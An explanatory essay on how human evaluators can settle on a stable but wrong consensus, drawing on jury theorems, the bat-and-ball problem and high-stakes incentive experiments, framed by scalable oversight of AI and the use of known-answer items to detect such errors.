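# Stable but wrong consensus among human evaluators and how questions with known answers reveal it

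## What known answers show that agreement cannot

People who judge the same question sometimes agree on a wrong answer. More care often corrects the error, but sometimes most of them keep the wrong answer even when they get more time, more pay, a chance to discuss it or help from an AI system. This is a stable wrong consensus. Nobody can detect one from the agreement itself, so psychologists and AI researchers have looked for it with questions whose answers they already knew.

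Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but when researchers asked a group of MIT students whether Philadelphia is, only about a third answered correctly, according to the trade publication RetailWire. Most said yes because Philadelphia is a large city with a famous history. Those who said yes also expected a very high share of the others to do the same, according to a Princeton Engineering profile of one of the researchers. John McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, also asked respondents how confident they were and found both groups about equally confident, so giving extra weight to the more confident votes does not change the wrong majority answer.

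The survey didn't give these respondents an hour to think or put them in groups, so the effect of extra effort is a guess. But an hour of thought may not help someone who doesn't know the capital, because most of what comes to mind on longer reflection (the city's size, the Liberty Bell, its years as the national capital) supports the first guess.

### Why people trust a verdict that has settled

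Anyone who trains or tests an AI system needs a standard for judging its output. Arithmetic can be checked with a proof or a calculator, but a summary of a long report, a piece of medical advice or an argument about policy can often be checked only by human judgment, and quick human judgment is unreliable. A common standard is therefore what people would conclude with more care. This standard is practical because testers can have people put in more effort until their verdict stops changing. The final verdict then looks like the careful conclusion, and it is easy to go on to treat it as correct.

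The same step appears in research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes sandwiching experiments, in which non-experts supervise a model that is better than they are at a task. They stop when they are convinced, and only then do experts who are better than both check the result. The long-run aim is a method that works without the experts. The non-experts' conviction would then be the only evidence that the result is right, so it matters how often people are firmly convinced of something false.

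### Terms, and four things to measure

An *evaluator* is a person who judges which answer to a question is right or better. An *effort level* is a fixed amount of time, reward, discussion or assistance that evaluators get, and *escalating effort* means moving to a higher level on the same question. Ten seconds and ten minutes are two effort levels, as are working alone and working in pairs. A *consensus* is agreement on one answer by at least a certain share of the evaluators, say 80%. The tester has to fix that share in advance, since otherwise almost any split could be called a consensus afterward. A *stable verdict* is a consensus answer that does not change when effort increases further. Stability is relative to the effort levels tried, so an answer that stays the same when evaluators get ten minutes instead of one may still change when they get a day.

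A *known-answer item* is a question whose answer the tester knows, and the evaluators do not, by a route independent of their judgment, such as a proof, a measurement or an official record. The *answer key* is the list of right answers to these items. With a key in hand it is possible to say exactly what a *stable wrong consensus* is: a stable verdict that contradicts a correct answer key. ("Correct" is there because keys contain mistakes too.)

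| | Verdict is right | Verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict is stable** | Evaluators have the answer; further effort adds nothing | Stable wrong consensus: further effort of the kinds tried leaves the error in place |
| **Verdict is not stable** | Right for now, though more effort may lose it | An error that more effort may still correct |

The lower row includes both consensus answers that later change and questions on which no answer ever reaches the threshold. A tester without an answer key can determine a question's row but not its column.

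On some questions, most people choose the wrong answer at their ordinary level of effort. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), the psychologist Asher Koriat gave 41 students 105 general-knowledge questions with two options each. He called a question *consensually correct* if at least 28 students chose the right answer, a majority too large to attribute to chance, and *consensually wrong* if at least 28 chose the wrong one. Thirty-five questions were consensually correct and 13 were consensually wrong. On the other 57, neither answer reached 28 votes.

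On the 13 consensually wrong questions, the students were right 22.9% of the time, while their average confidence was 69.2% on a scale where 50% meant a pure guess. They were also more confident when they gave the wrong answer than when they gave the right one. On the consensually correct questions, the reverse was true, so confidence went with the popularity of an answer. Koriat also had the students answer all the questions again after a short break, and a student was more likely to repeat an answer if it was the popular one. Repeatability is therefore not a reliable sign of truth. However, Koriat collected deceptive questions on purpose, so 13 in 105 is not an estimate of how common they are in ordinary life. Answering a second time also doesn't amount to making more effort, so a consensually wrong question is only a candidate for a stable wrong consensus.

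To find out whether it becomes one, a tester needs four quantities:

- accuracy, the share of evaluators whose answer matches the key;
- agreement, the share who give the most common answer, whatever it is;
- confidence, how likely evaluators think it is that their own answer is right;
- the change in each of these when effort rises.

It is a concern when agreement and confidence rise while accuracy stays low or falls. If all three rise together, the extra effort is working.

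Accuracy has to be measured for each question, because an average over many questions can hide a wrong consensus. Suppose evaluators are right 78% of the time over 100 two-choice questions. They could be right 78% of the time on every question, in which case the majority is always right. They could also be right 95% of the time on eighty questions and 10% of the time on the other twenty, where nine in ten evaluators agree on the wrong answer.

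### Scattered errors

A high error rate doesn't always produce a wrong consensus, because evaluators who are wrong may choose different answers. If 40% of evaluators pick the right answer to a four-option question and the rest split 30%, 20% and 10% over the wrong ones, the right answer still has the most support. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated how often the right answer gets the most votes when people vote independently with these probabilities. The chance is 0.512 with 11 voters, 0.873 with 101 and 0.998 with 601, so a large group can be very reliable even when 60% of its members are wrong.

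Now move the numbers slightly. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, consider a question on which 30% pick the right answer, 40% pick one particular wrong answer, and the two remaining options get 15% each. The error rate has gone from 60% to 70%, which is not a dramatic change, but a large group will now almost always put the wrong answer first. What decides the outcome is whether some single wrong answer attracts more people than the right one. (In neither case would there be a consensus at an 80% threshold. The second case is the one where pushing evaluators towards agreement could produce a wrong consensus.)

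The meaning of a figure like "40% correct" depends on how many options the question has. On a two-choice puzzle, everyone who errs picks the same wrong answer, so any accuracy below 50% means that a majority chose it. On a four-choice exam question, errors can be split among three wrong answers, so the right answer may be comfortably ahead with 40%.

### More evaluators

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 when adding evaluators makes a majority verdict more reliable. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each evaluator is right with the same probability *p*, and their errors are independent. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, that probability falls toward 0, so the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

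If each of three evaluators is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right when all three are right, which has probability 0.4³ = 0.064, or when exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288. The total is 0.352, lower than the 0.4 of a single evaluator. The probability falls to about 0.25 for 11 evaluators and about 0.02 for 101, because the share of right votes in a large group comes very close to 40%, which is short of a majority.

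People do worse than a coin flip only when something they have in common misleads them. Ignorance alone is not enough, and Goodin and Estlund mention the doubt that anyone ever does worse, since someone who knows nothing should be right half the time. They give the example of voters who all take their cue from the same misleading sources. The fame of Philadelphia misleads people in the same way.

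But if evaluators share a misleading source, their errors are not independent, even if they never talked to each other, and Condorcet's assumption fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes that correlate people's errors even under a secret ballot: shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even shared noise or heat in the room. When one evaluator gets a question wrong, it is more likely that something about the question is misleading, and so more likely that the next evaluator will get it wrong too.

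In Condorcet's model, each vote depends directly on the truth. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, assume instead that the truth produces a body of evidence that every juror sees, and that the votes depend only on that evidence. Each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal reader would. But the evidence is sometimes misleading, and then even an ideal reader would get the answer wrong. Their example is an innocent person's hair that the wind has carried to a crime scene. They prove that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors cancels out mistakes in reading the evidence but doesn't make the evidence any less misleading.

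Suppose the evidence points to the right answer on four questions out of five, and each evaluator has a 0.6 probability of reading it as an ideal reader would. The last column of the table is then four fifths of the first column plus one fifth of the second.

| Evaluators | Independent, each right with probability 0.6 | Independent, each right with probability 0.4 | Shared evidence, misleading on one question in five |
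|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0.589 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.247 | 0.652 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.021 | 0.787 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0.800 |

Going from 101 evaluators to a million improves accuracy by about one percentage point. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, then under these assumptions even a unanimous vote of ten million people has a one in five chance of being wrong, because they all looked at the same thing.

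The mix of errors also changes, which seems to me more important. With one evaluator, the questions with misleading evidence account for about 27% of wrong verdicts, and the rest are ordinary slips. With 101 evaluators, there are fewer than half as many wrong verdicts, but about 92% of them come from the misleading questions, on which a new group would reliably reach the same wrong answer.

 Better judging removes the scattered mistakes first and leaves the shared ones.

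Discussion lets evaluators learn what the others know, which should make each of them a better judge. But it also leaves them all relying on the same sources, so their votes are no longer independent checks on one another.

### Exchanging "right" and "wrong"

For two-choice questions, the votes alone cannot show whether the majority is right. If the answer key for any set of votes is reversed, every answer marked right becomes wrong and vice versa, so 80% accuracy becomes 20%. The measures of agreement stay the same because none of them is calculated from the key. These include the size of each majority, how often two evaluators match, how many people changed their answer when they got more time, how quickly the group converged, and how confident everyone was.

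The same is true of reversing the key on only some questions. Ten two-choice questions have 1,024 possible keys, and the agreement data fit all of them equally well. More effort does not solve this, because a verdict is stable when it matches earlier verdicts, and checking for that still only compares votes with other votes.

Goodin and Estlund reach the same point from Condorcet's theorem. If a large group of independent voters splits 60 to 40, each voter's chance of being right on that question must be about 0.6 or about 0.4, and the vote alone cannot show which. One way to choose is to assume charitably that people are usually right more often than wrong, which favors the higher figure. This assumption makes a bigger majority more persuasive, since it is harder to believe that people are right only 30% of the time than that they are right 49.9% of the time. But Goodin and Estlund point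 to the US Senate's vote on the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which went 98% to 2%. It is hard to believe that senators were either 98% or 2% reliable on such a matter. They argue that nearly all of the senators more likely relied on President Johnson's false account of events.

There is some basis for assuming that a consensus is right. In simulations by McCoy, majorities of 90% were right about 90% of the time, while majorities of 55% did little better than chance. On eight of Koriat's questions, more than 90% of the students chose the same answer, and that answer was right on seven of them. So agreement is evidence of correctness on average, for a given mix of questions. But these results depend on how McCoy generated the questions and which ones Koriat picked, and the votes alone don't show which of the eight questions the majority got wrong.

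McCoy shows that confidence can fail to reveal a wrong majority even when everyone reasons perfectly. Suppose people start out believing, with probability 7/12, that Philadelphia is the capital. If it were the capital, 20 people in 21 would have the impression that it is, but two in three have that impression even though it is not. Each person then updates on their own impression by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence. Those who vote yes end up 2/3 confident and those who vote no end up 5/6 confident, and the yes votes win two to one.

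Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and most people say so when asked. Suppose they initially assign yes a probability of 1/3. If Columbia is the capital, two in three will have the impression that it is, and if it is not, one in six will. Yes again wins two to one, with yes voters 2/3 confident and no voters 5/6 confident. These are the same votes and confidence as before, but the right answer is now the opposite, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right.

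McCoy's remedy is to also ask people how they expect others to vote, and then choose the answer that is more popular than they predicted. In the Philadelphia example, the average forecast is 81% yes but the actual figure is 67%, so "no" wins. In the Columbia example, the average forecast is 42% yes, which the actual vote exceeds, so "yes" wins. In his tests on geography, trivia, art prices and skin lesions, this rule beat both majority voting and voting weighted by confidence. However, it needs some people who know the right answer and foresee the popular mistake, so it cannot work if everyone makes the same error. It also relies on a theory of how people form their forecasts, and McCoy could test that theory only by comparing the results with answers he already had.

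Known-answer items can show whether evaluators tend to be right or wrong because the answer key doesn't come from their votes. In the earlier example of a 60 to 40 split, suppose that evaluators are equally competent on every question. If a tester gives 101 of them one known-answer item and the majority gets it right, that is strong evidence of competence, since this result is about 47 times as likely if each evaluator is right with probability 0.6 as it is with probability 0.4. But the same person can judge one question well and another badly. Koriat's students were right about 80% of the time on questions where the majority answer was correct and about 23% of the time on questions where it was wrong. A test therefore needs enough items, including ones that mislead people in the ways the real questions might.

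The answer key also has to be independent of the evaluators. If a tester writes the key by polling a panel with the same background and sources as the evaluators, the panel will tend to make the same mistakes, and a match with the key will show only more agreement. For the capital of Pennsylvania, the tester should check the state's constitution or official records rather than ask another hundred students.

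## Hints and repetition on the bat-and-ball problem

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10 and x = 0.05. Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd recounts that Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick wrote about the problem in 2002 and that Frederick included it in his Cognitive Reflection Test three years later. The test is a set of short questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. The problem makes a good known-answer item because one line of arithmetic is enough to check the answer, but it has become famous. In *From bias to sound intuiting* (2021), Boissin, Caparos and colleagues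 gave it to 123 people online with no time limit. Nineteen had seen it before and answered correctly, and the researchers excluded them because they may have remembered the answer. Of the other 104, 21.2% were right.

The wrong answers are nearly all the same, so the right answer can't come first with so few votes. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, offered people three wrong options along with the right one, and on the first and last problems 95% to 100% of the wrong answers were the equivalent of 10 cents. This is probably because people all do the same calculation, subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, a paper on errors in judgment, argues for this explanation from the exactness of the answer, since a vague hunch would produce a spread of guesses.

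### Asking people to think again

In *The formation and revision of intuitions*, Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick (2023) describe 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mostly on this problem, in which they tried many ways of getting people to reconsider. People who solve the problem take much longer than those who don't. But Meyer says in CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* that encouraging people to take extra time has little effect, though time pressure makes right answers much rarer.

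Many people also answered incorrectly after stronger hints. In one version, with a total of $110 and a difference of $100, Meyer and Frederick asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5 before responding. Most still answered $10, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023). This is a much bigger hint than a request to be careful, because thinking of $5 is probably the hardest part of the problem. Checking it only requires adding $5 for the ball and $105 for the bat to get $110.

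Byrd reports that nearly half of the online participants kept the answer of 10 cents even after the researchers told them outright that it was wrong. In the most extreme version, the researchers stated that the answer was $5 and asked people to enter the number 5, and 23% still got it wrong.

Meyer and Frederick sort people by how they respond to being told that 10 is wrong. The "reflective" solve the problem on their first try. The "careless" answer 10 but change to 5 after the correction. The "hopeless" don't find the right answer even then, because they can't or won't work it out. A stable wrong consensus forms from hopeless errors, because they persist after the correction.

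But researchers can give this hint only if they know that 10 is wrong. If they don't know the answer, they can ask people to think harder, which did little here, but they can't tell them which answer to give up. On a question with no known answer, careless people may therefore keep their wrong answer just as hopeless people do.

"Hopeless" is also a harsh word for a mixed group. Whatever makes someone enter another number after reading that the answer is 5, it isn't trouble with algebra. Some of these people probably weren't reading, or were being stubborn, and the same goes for some of those who kept 10 cents under the weaker hints. The economist who wrote the Marginal Revolution post suggested that a few might have been pulling the researchers' legs and wished for a version with payment for right answers, though he didn't think jokes explained the result. (Other researchers have offered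 rewards worth a month's income on the Cognitive Reflection Test.)

### Checking one's own answer

One of Meyer and Frederick's experiments is harder to explain by inattention. They told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball cost $10. A second group had to work out both prices from the problem, and most of them arrived at the same prices. The researchers then asked everyone whether the two prices differed by $100. The difference is $90, and hardly anyone in the first group got this wrong. But three quarters of those who had worked out these prices themselves tried to argue that the difference was $100.

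People who produced the wrong prices may be worse at arithmetic than average, but that can't explain such a large gap. They made up more than half of their group. If three quarters of them couldn't subtract 10 from 100, more than a third of the first group should have failed too, assuming the two groups were alike to begin with. More likely, they could do the subtraction but their earlier answer interfered. Meyer's explanation is that a mistake often corrupts the later reasoning that would otherwise expose it.

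This suggests that people are poor at checking answers they have already given, and that someone new may do better if asked the right question. A new person says no when asked whether $100 and $10 differ by $100, but if asked for the price of the ball, they will probably say $10 and then have the same trouble checking that answer as everyone else.

Meyer and Frederick also found that people were especially likely to keep an answer that was approximately correct. Prices of $100 and $10 add up to the right total, and their difference is $90 instead of $100, which is close enough to pass a loose check. According to Meyer, the only thing that stopped people from giving the tempting answer was changing the question so that the easy calculation no longer gave a plausible result. If the bat costs only $10 more than the ball, for example, subtraction gives $100 for the ball and $10 for the bat. This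 error is hard to miss because the bat has to be the more expensive item.

Meyer expects the same thing to happen with money. Someone who borrows $100 and pays back $10 a month for a year pays $120 in total, which looks like 20% interest. But the borrower returns most of the money long before the year is over, so the effective annual rate is 41.3%. He predicts that people will keep saying 20% even after someone points out the early repayments. This is a prediction rather than a finding, but it shows where to look for stable errors outside of puzzles, which is wherever an easy calculation produces a believable number.

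### Fifty versions of the same problem

People may need practice rather than hints. Raoelison and De Neys paid 62 people £5 each to work through 110 problems in a session of up to an hour. Fifty were bat-and-ball problems with new content. In one, a building has 340 dogs and cats in total and 300 more dogs than cats. The correct number of cats is 20, but the tempting answer is 40. Another fifty problems looked much the same but gave the number of dogs directly, so subtracting it from the total gave the correct answer. The last ten were simple additions. Nobody told the participants whether their answers were right.

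Participants answered every problem twice. They had to give the first answer within five seconds while holding a pattern of crosses in memory, so they had little chance to work anything out. Then they saw the problem again and could take as long as they liked.

Thirty-eight of the 62 participants (61%) gave mostly wrong answers throughout, both before and after reflection. Fourteen (23%) had the right final answer on the first problem and usually stayed right. Only ten (16%) started out wrong and later worked out the solution, always before the twentieth problem. Because insight came early or not at all, Raoelison and De Neys doubt that a longer session would have helped. They could also rule out that participants were too bored to read the problems, because the same participants answered 99% of the easy ones correctly after reflection.

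Repetition therefore reduced the wrong majority from roughly 77% to roughly 61% over an hour. This counts as a stable wrong consensus if the threshold is 60%, but with a threshold of 80% there was never a consensus.

People may also have become more comfortable with the mistake. People often slow down when something about a problem bothers them, even if they can't say what. On the first problem, participants who gave a wrong final answer took about 0.7 seconds longer than participants who correctly answered an easy problem. By the last problem, the gap had shrunk to about 0.4 seconds. This is weak evidence because the times varied so much between people, but the gap should have grown if repetition had been making them suspicious.

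### A short explanation

An explanation had a much larger effect. After their participants answered the original problem, Boissin and colleagues told them that the answer was 5 cents and that many people wrongly think it is 10. Without using algebra, they pointed out that a 10-cent ball would bring the total to $1.20 and showed that 5 cents and $1.05 add up to $1.10. On the next problem, about a banana and an apple, 68.3% of the participants were right, up from 21.2%.

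That first test had no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from practice. Boissin and colleagues therefore ran two more studies in which half the participants got the explanation and the other half solved the same problems without it. Everyone again gave a quick answer and then a final one with no time limit. The table shows only final answers and leaves out people who already knew the original problem.

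| | Right before | Right after | People who stayed mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, no explanation | 17.2% | 26.6% | 73.3% |
| First study, explanation | 13.8% | 48.2% | 43.6% |
| Second study, no explanation | 6.4% | 12.1% | 86.1% |
| Second study, explanation | 15.3% | 62.5% | 31.9% |

The second study had three explained problems instead of two, which may be why more people improved. In *Adieu Bias* (2024), Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 147 French speakers and added two other kinds of trick question. In one, a vivid description of a person tempts people to ignore how rare such people are in the sample. In the other, people judge two facts together to be more likely than one of them alone. Across all three tasks, the share of correct final answers rose from 51.5% to 84.2% with an explanation, and from 42.8% to 44.2% without one.

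Part of the benefit remained two months after the second study, when Boissin and colleagues retested 34 of the 47 people who had received the explanation. Their accuracy had risen from 12.3% before the explanation to 66.4% immediately after it, and was 51.5% at the retest. A second round of explanations raised it to about 75%. Nine of the 34 had stayed wrong throughout the first round, but after the second they gave the correct final answer on about 41% of the problems. This group is very small, but its improvement is a reason not to treat "hopeless" as a permanent trait.

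People can do well on these problems without understanding them, because the right answer is always half the tempting one. To test for this shortcut, Boissin and colleagues added a problem in which a bat and two balls cost $2.60 and the bat costs $2.00 more than the two balls. Subtracting the $2.00 leaves 60 cents for four balls, so one ball costs 15 cents. Someone who has only learned to halve the tempting answer will say 30 cents. Correct answers to this kind of problem rose from 14.8% to 42.1% with the explanation and from 6.4% to 14.1% without it, so at least some people had understood the structure. Those who hadn't improved on the ordinary problems tended to halve more often after the explanation, so they seem to have learned only the shortcut.

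What people learned was also narrow. They did no better than the control group on other trick questions, such as what place you are in after passing the runner in second place. (You are in second place, not first.)

### More effort and a new way of seeing the problem

Boissin and colleagues point out that nobody learns algebra from scratch in five minutes. Most of the people who improved must already have known enough to solve the problem, and the explanation got them to use it. This helps explain why extra time has only a weak effect. People who reread the problem or repeat the subtraction without changing how they understand it will get 10 cents again. If they notice that "a dollar more than the ball" doesn't mean "a dollar", the right answer is easy to find. Most of those who improved could soon give it within the eight seconds this experiment allowed for a first answer.

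The control groups got no help, and more than 90% of the people in them who started out wrong stayed wrong. They had the same opportunity to think, since they solved the same extra problems with no time limit.

Boissin and colleagues could write their explanation because they knew the answer and which mistake people make. Someone who relies on evaluators to find the answer would benefit most from such an explanation but can't write it, though they can give the evaluators more time. An evaluator who has seen the solution could explain it to the others, but with a harder question there may be no such person.

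Psychologists disagree about whether people who get the problem right do so by reflecting or by intuition. On the traditional view, everyone first thinks of 10 cents and some people then correct themselves. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, question this using seven studies, and experiments that ask for two answers have often found that people whose final answer is right had it right the first time. Meyer objects that many of these quick solutions came late in a series of similar problems, when people may have been applying a method they had worked out earlier. Data from Raoelison and De Neys give his objection some support. Of the 14 people whose final answers were right from the start, only five also had the right quick answer at once, and most of the others had to correct themselves at least once first. The role of reflection may also depend on the question. Byrd, Joseph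 and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, had people think aloud while solving trick questions that involve no mathematics, and found that most right answers did involve reflection. The dispute matters for predicting the effect of more time. If right answers come from reflection, more time could help anyone who uses it to question their first answer. If they mostly come from intuition, people who get the problem right do so almost immediately, and more time may do little for the rest because they see no reason to doubt their answer.

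### Accuracy, agreement, confidence and time

Of the four quantities a tester needs, these experiments measured accuracy best. They also come close to measuring agreement, because almost everyone who gets the problem wrong answers 10 cents, so the error rate is about the same as the share who agree on that answer. They measured the change with effort by comparing results before and after repetition or an explanation, and between quick and slow answers. They measured confidence less thoroughly.

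Boissin and colleagues asked for a confidence rating from 0% to 100% after each answer, and compared ratings for wrong answers to the trick problems with ratings for right answers to the easy ones. Before any explanation, people were only 1 to 8 percentage points less confident when they were wrong. After the explanation, the difference among those who still got the problems wrong in the second study was 29.7 points for quick answers but only 10.7 points for final answers. People who doubted their quick answer and then corrected it no longer count among the wrong final answers, which would make the difference smaller even if nobody's doubts had faded with time to think.

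Doubt may also help predict who can learn. In both studies, the people who improved after the explanation tended to be less sure of their wrong answers beforehand, although the difference wasn't statistically reliable. A conference poster by Raoelison, Janssen and De Neys (2019) suggests that feedback, too, could work better for people who already sense that their answer may be wrong. If so, the people who are surest of their wrong answers are the hardest to correct, and nobody can tell from their confidence that they are wrong.

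Boissin and colleagues also measured the effect of extra time alone. Before any explanation, participants were right on 5% to 12% of their quick answers, which they gave within eight seconds while memorizing a pattern. When they could then take as long as they liked, their accuracy rose by between 1 and 7 percentage points, depending on the group. But they spent only about 7.5 seconds on average on the final answer, while people who solve the original problem correctly typically need more than 30. We therefore learn more from these results about offering people time than about what they could do if they used it. The participants had little reason to use it, since the researchers paid them £5 an hour whether or not they got the answers right.

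## Rewards worth a month's income on four reasoning tasks

Economists often object that experiments on reasoning errors give people too little incentive to think hard, and they expect high enough stakes to improve the answers. Raising the reward is therefore another way to increase effort.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested the effect of large rewards on four reasoning tasks with 1,236 students in Nairobi. They chose Kenya because they could afford very large rewards there. Some students could earn a $130 bonus for a right answer, slightly more than the median participant's monthly income of about $120. Others could earn $1.30, a normal amount for a laboratory experiment at local prices.

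Each student worked on two of four tasks and answered two questions on each. The first task carried no bonus, and students weren't told that there would be one later. They learned of the bonus on screen before the second task. The researchers then picked one of the two answers to that task at random and paid the bonus if it was right. They chose one bonus size at random for each whole session, because laboratory staff worried that students in the same room would compare payments.

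The comparison between $1.30 (636 students) and $130 (600 students) is therefore randomized. The comparison with no bonus is weaker because the unpaid task always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain a difference. No student answered the same question at two levels of pay, so the results show how the share of right answers differed between groups, but not whether higher pay would have changed any one student's answer.

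### The questions

Two questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test. One was the bat-and-ball problem with prices in shillings. The other asked how long 10 nurses need to measure the blood pressure of 10 patients if 5 nurses need 5 minutes for 5 patients. The correct answer is 5 minutes, because each nurse takes 5 minutes per patient and they all work at once. The tempting answer is 10 minutes.

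The second task was about base rates, meaning how common something is before any test. In the mammography problem, 1% of the women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. How likely is it that a woman with a positive test has cancer? Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive. Of the other 990, about 95 test positive. That makes 103 positive tests, of which 8 come from women with cancer, and 8/103 is about 7.8%. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

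(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 0.078

A common wrong answer is 80%, the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive. It doesn't account for how few of the women have cancer. A similar problem about drunk drivers has a right answer of about 10% and a tempting wrong answer of 55%. Students got one problem in percentages and the other in counts with a diagram, a format that usually makes such problems easier.

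The third task was the Wason selection task. Four cards have a number on one side and a color on the other, and they show 3, 8, green and brown. A friend claims that every card with an even number is green on the back, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to check this. The right choices are the 8, because it might be brown on the back, and the brown card, because it might have an even number on the back. The green card is no help, since the friend never said that odd cards can't be green. In a more familiar version with the same logic, the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 18, and the cards show a beer, a soda, a 16-year-old and a 25-year-old. The right choices are the beer and the 16-year-old.

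The last task measured anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift toward an irrelevant number. Students generated a number, either about 20 or about 80, from the last digit of their phone number and their year of birth. They said whether a quantity, such as the minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below that number, then estimated the quantity.

### More time, few extra right answers

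Students spent about as long on a question for $1.30 as for nothing. For $130 they spent 39% longer, or 72 seconds more on average. The table shows the effect on accuracy. The last column compares the time students spent for $130 and for $1.30.

| | Right, no bonus | Right, $1.30 | Right, $130 | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 34% | 38% | 48% | 35% |
| Base rates, in percentages | 11% | 11% | 8% | 47% |
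| Base rates, in counts | 25% | 25% | 33% | 52% |
| Wason, numbers and colors | 12% | 19% | 14% | 30% |
| Wason, drinking age | 53% | 59% | 62% | 28% |

Only the 10-point gain on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically reliable. It amounts to about 0.2 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.10 to 0.15 that Enke and colleagues cite from studies in which paying schoolchildren raised test scores. In the anchoring task, raising the irrelevant number by 10 raised estimates by about 5, whatever the pay. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates on the other tasks ranged from about 40% to 90%.

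The average payouts, minus the fee for showing up, also imply that roughly a quarter of the students won the bonus, whether it was $1.30 or $130.

The evidence against a gain is stronger on some tasks than on others. On the two abstract versions, the data rule out an improvement of more than 3 or 4 percentage points. On the base-rate problem in counts, they allow for a gain of up to 18 points, so the bonus may have helped there as much as it did on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Some of the right answers to that version may also have been lucky. The researchers accepted anything within five points of the exact figure, which includes 8 and 10, two numbers that appear in the text of the mammography problem.

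The researchers also asked 68 people to predict the results, after telling them how students did without a bonus. According to an earlier version of the paper by Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2020), also titled *Cognitive Biases*, 45 of them were researchers, mostly experimental economists, and 23 were Harvard students who had taken a graduate course in the subject. On average, they expected the small bonus to raise performance by about 25% and the large one by another 25%. They also overestimated how much longer students would think, predicting about 25% more time for the small bonus, which made almost no difference, and another 40% to 60% for the large one, which added 39%. A tester who relies on the same intuition will trust the judgments of well-paid evaluators too much.

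### Were the wrong answers the same?

Errors that remain common despite a large reward are a wrong consensus only if people give the same wrong answer. The researchers counted how often students gave the best-known wrong answer to each question. In the Wason task, they counted two common mistakes, and the table uses the more frequent one in each version. The last column shows what fraction of the wrong answers given for the $130 reward were the common mistake.

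| | No bonus | $1.30 | $130 | Share of all errors at $130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test: 10 instead of 5 | 54% | 48% | 39% | 75% |
| Base rates, in percentages: 80% or 55% | 33% | 38% | 27% | 29% |
| Base rates, in counts: 80 or 55 | 33% | 31% | 34% | 50% |
| Wason, numbers and colors: 8 and green | 32% | 30% | 34% | 40% |
| Wason, drinking age: only the drinker | 13% | 17% | 15% | 39% |

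None of these answers comes close to a consensus at an 80% threshold. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, most errors were the same, and without a bonus the wrong answer had a majority. But this was also where the reward worked best. For $130, more students gave the right answer (48%) than the tempting one (39%). Someone without an answer key would have seen the most popular answer change as the pay rose and could have concluded that the verdict wasn't stable. (These figures combine two questions, so the lead may not have changed on both.)

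On the base-rate problem in percentages, the larger bonus reduced the share of students who ignored the base rate from 38% to 27%, but accuracy didn't improve and the wrong answers became more scattered. Apparently, some students realized that 80% couldn't be right but didn't know how to find the right number, so they gave a different wrong one. The drop may be partly chance, since the share without a bonus was 33%, not reliably different from 27%.

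Although scattered, the students' answers tended to be far too high, and a $130 reward brought them no closer to the right number on average. A coarser question could turn these errors into agreement on a wrong answer. Everyone who answered 60%, 70% or 80% would have said yes if asked whether a woman with a positive test probably has cancer.

The abstract Wason task is the best candidate for a stable wrong verdict. For $130, 34% of students chose the 8 and the green card while 14% chose the right pair, so a large group voting on combinations would almost always pick the wrong one. The earlier version of the paper lists every combination students chose, pooled across pay levels. There were 13 in the task with green and brown cards. Adding these up card by card shows much more agreement. 73% correctly turned over the 8, but 62% turned over the useless green card and 65% wrongly left the brown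 card alone. If students voted on each card separately, the majority would be wrong about two of the four, and both errors would count as consensus at a 60% threshold.

On the drinking-age version, the right answer won easily at every level of pay, and the errors were spread over many combinations.

Anchoring produced no single wrong answer for the students to agree on, since only 4% to 7% gave the irrelevant number itself as their estimate. But students who started from 80 gave estimates about 30 higher on average than those who started from 20. If a whole panel starts from the same misleading figure, such as a colleague's first guess, its members may give different estimates that are all pulled in the same direction. This error can be detected without an answer key by giving a second panel a different starting figure and checking whether the estimates move.

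### Confidence

At the end of the session, the students rated their confidence in each answer on a scale up to 7. The averages were 6.2 for the Cognitive Reflection Test and the Wason task, 5.3 for base rates and 4.6 for anchoring. Students with the larger bonus were not reliably more or less confident.

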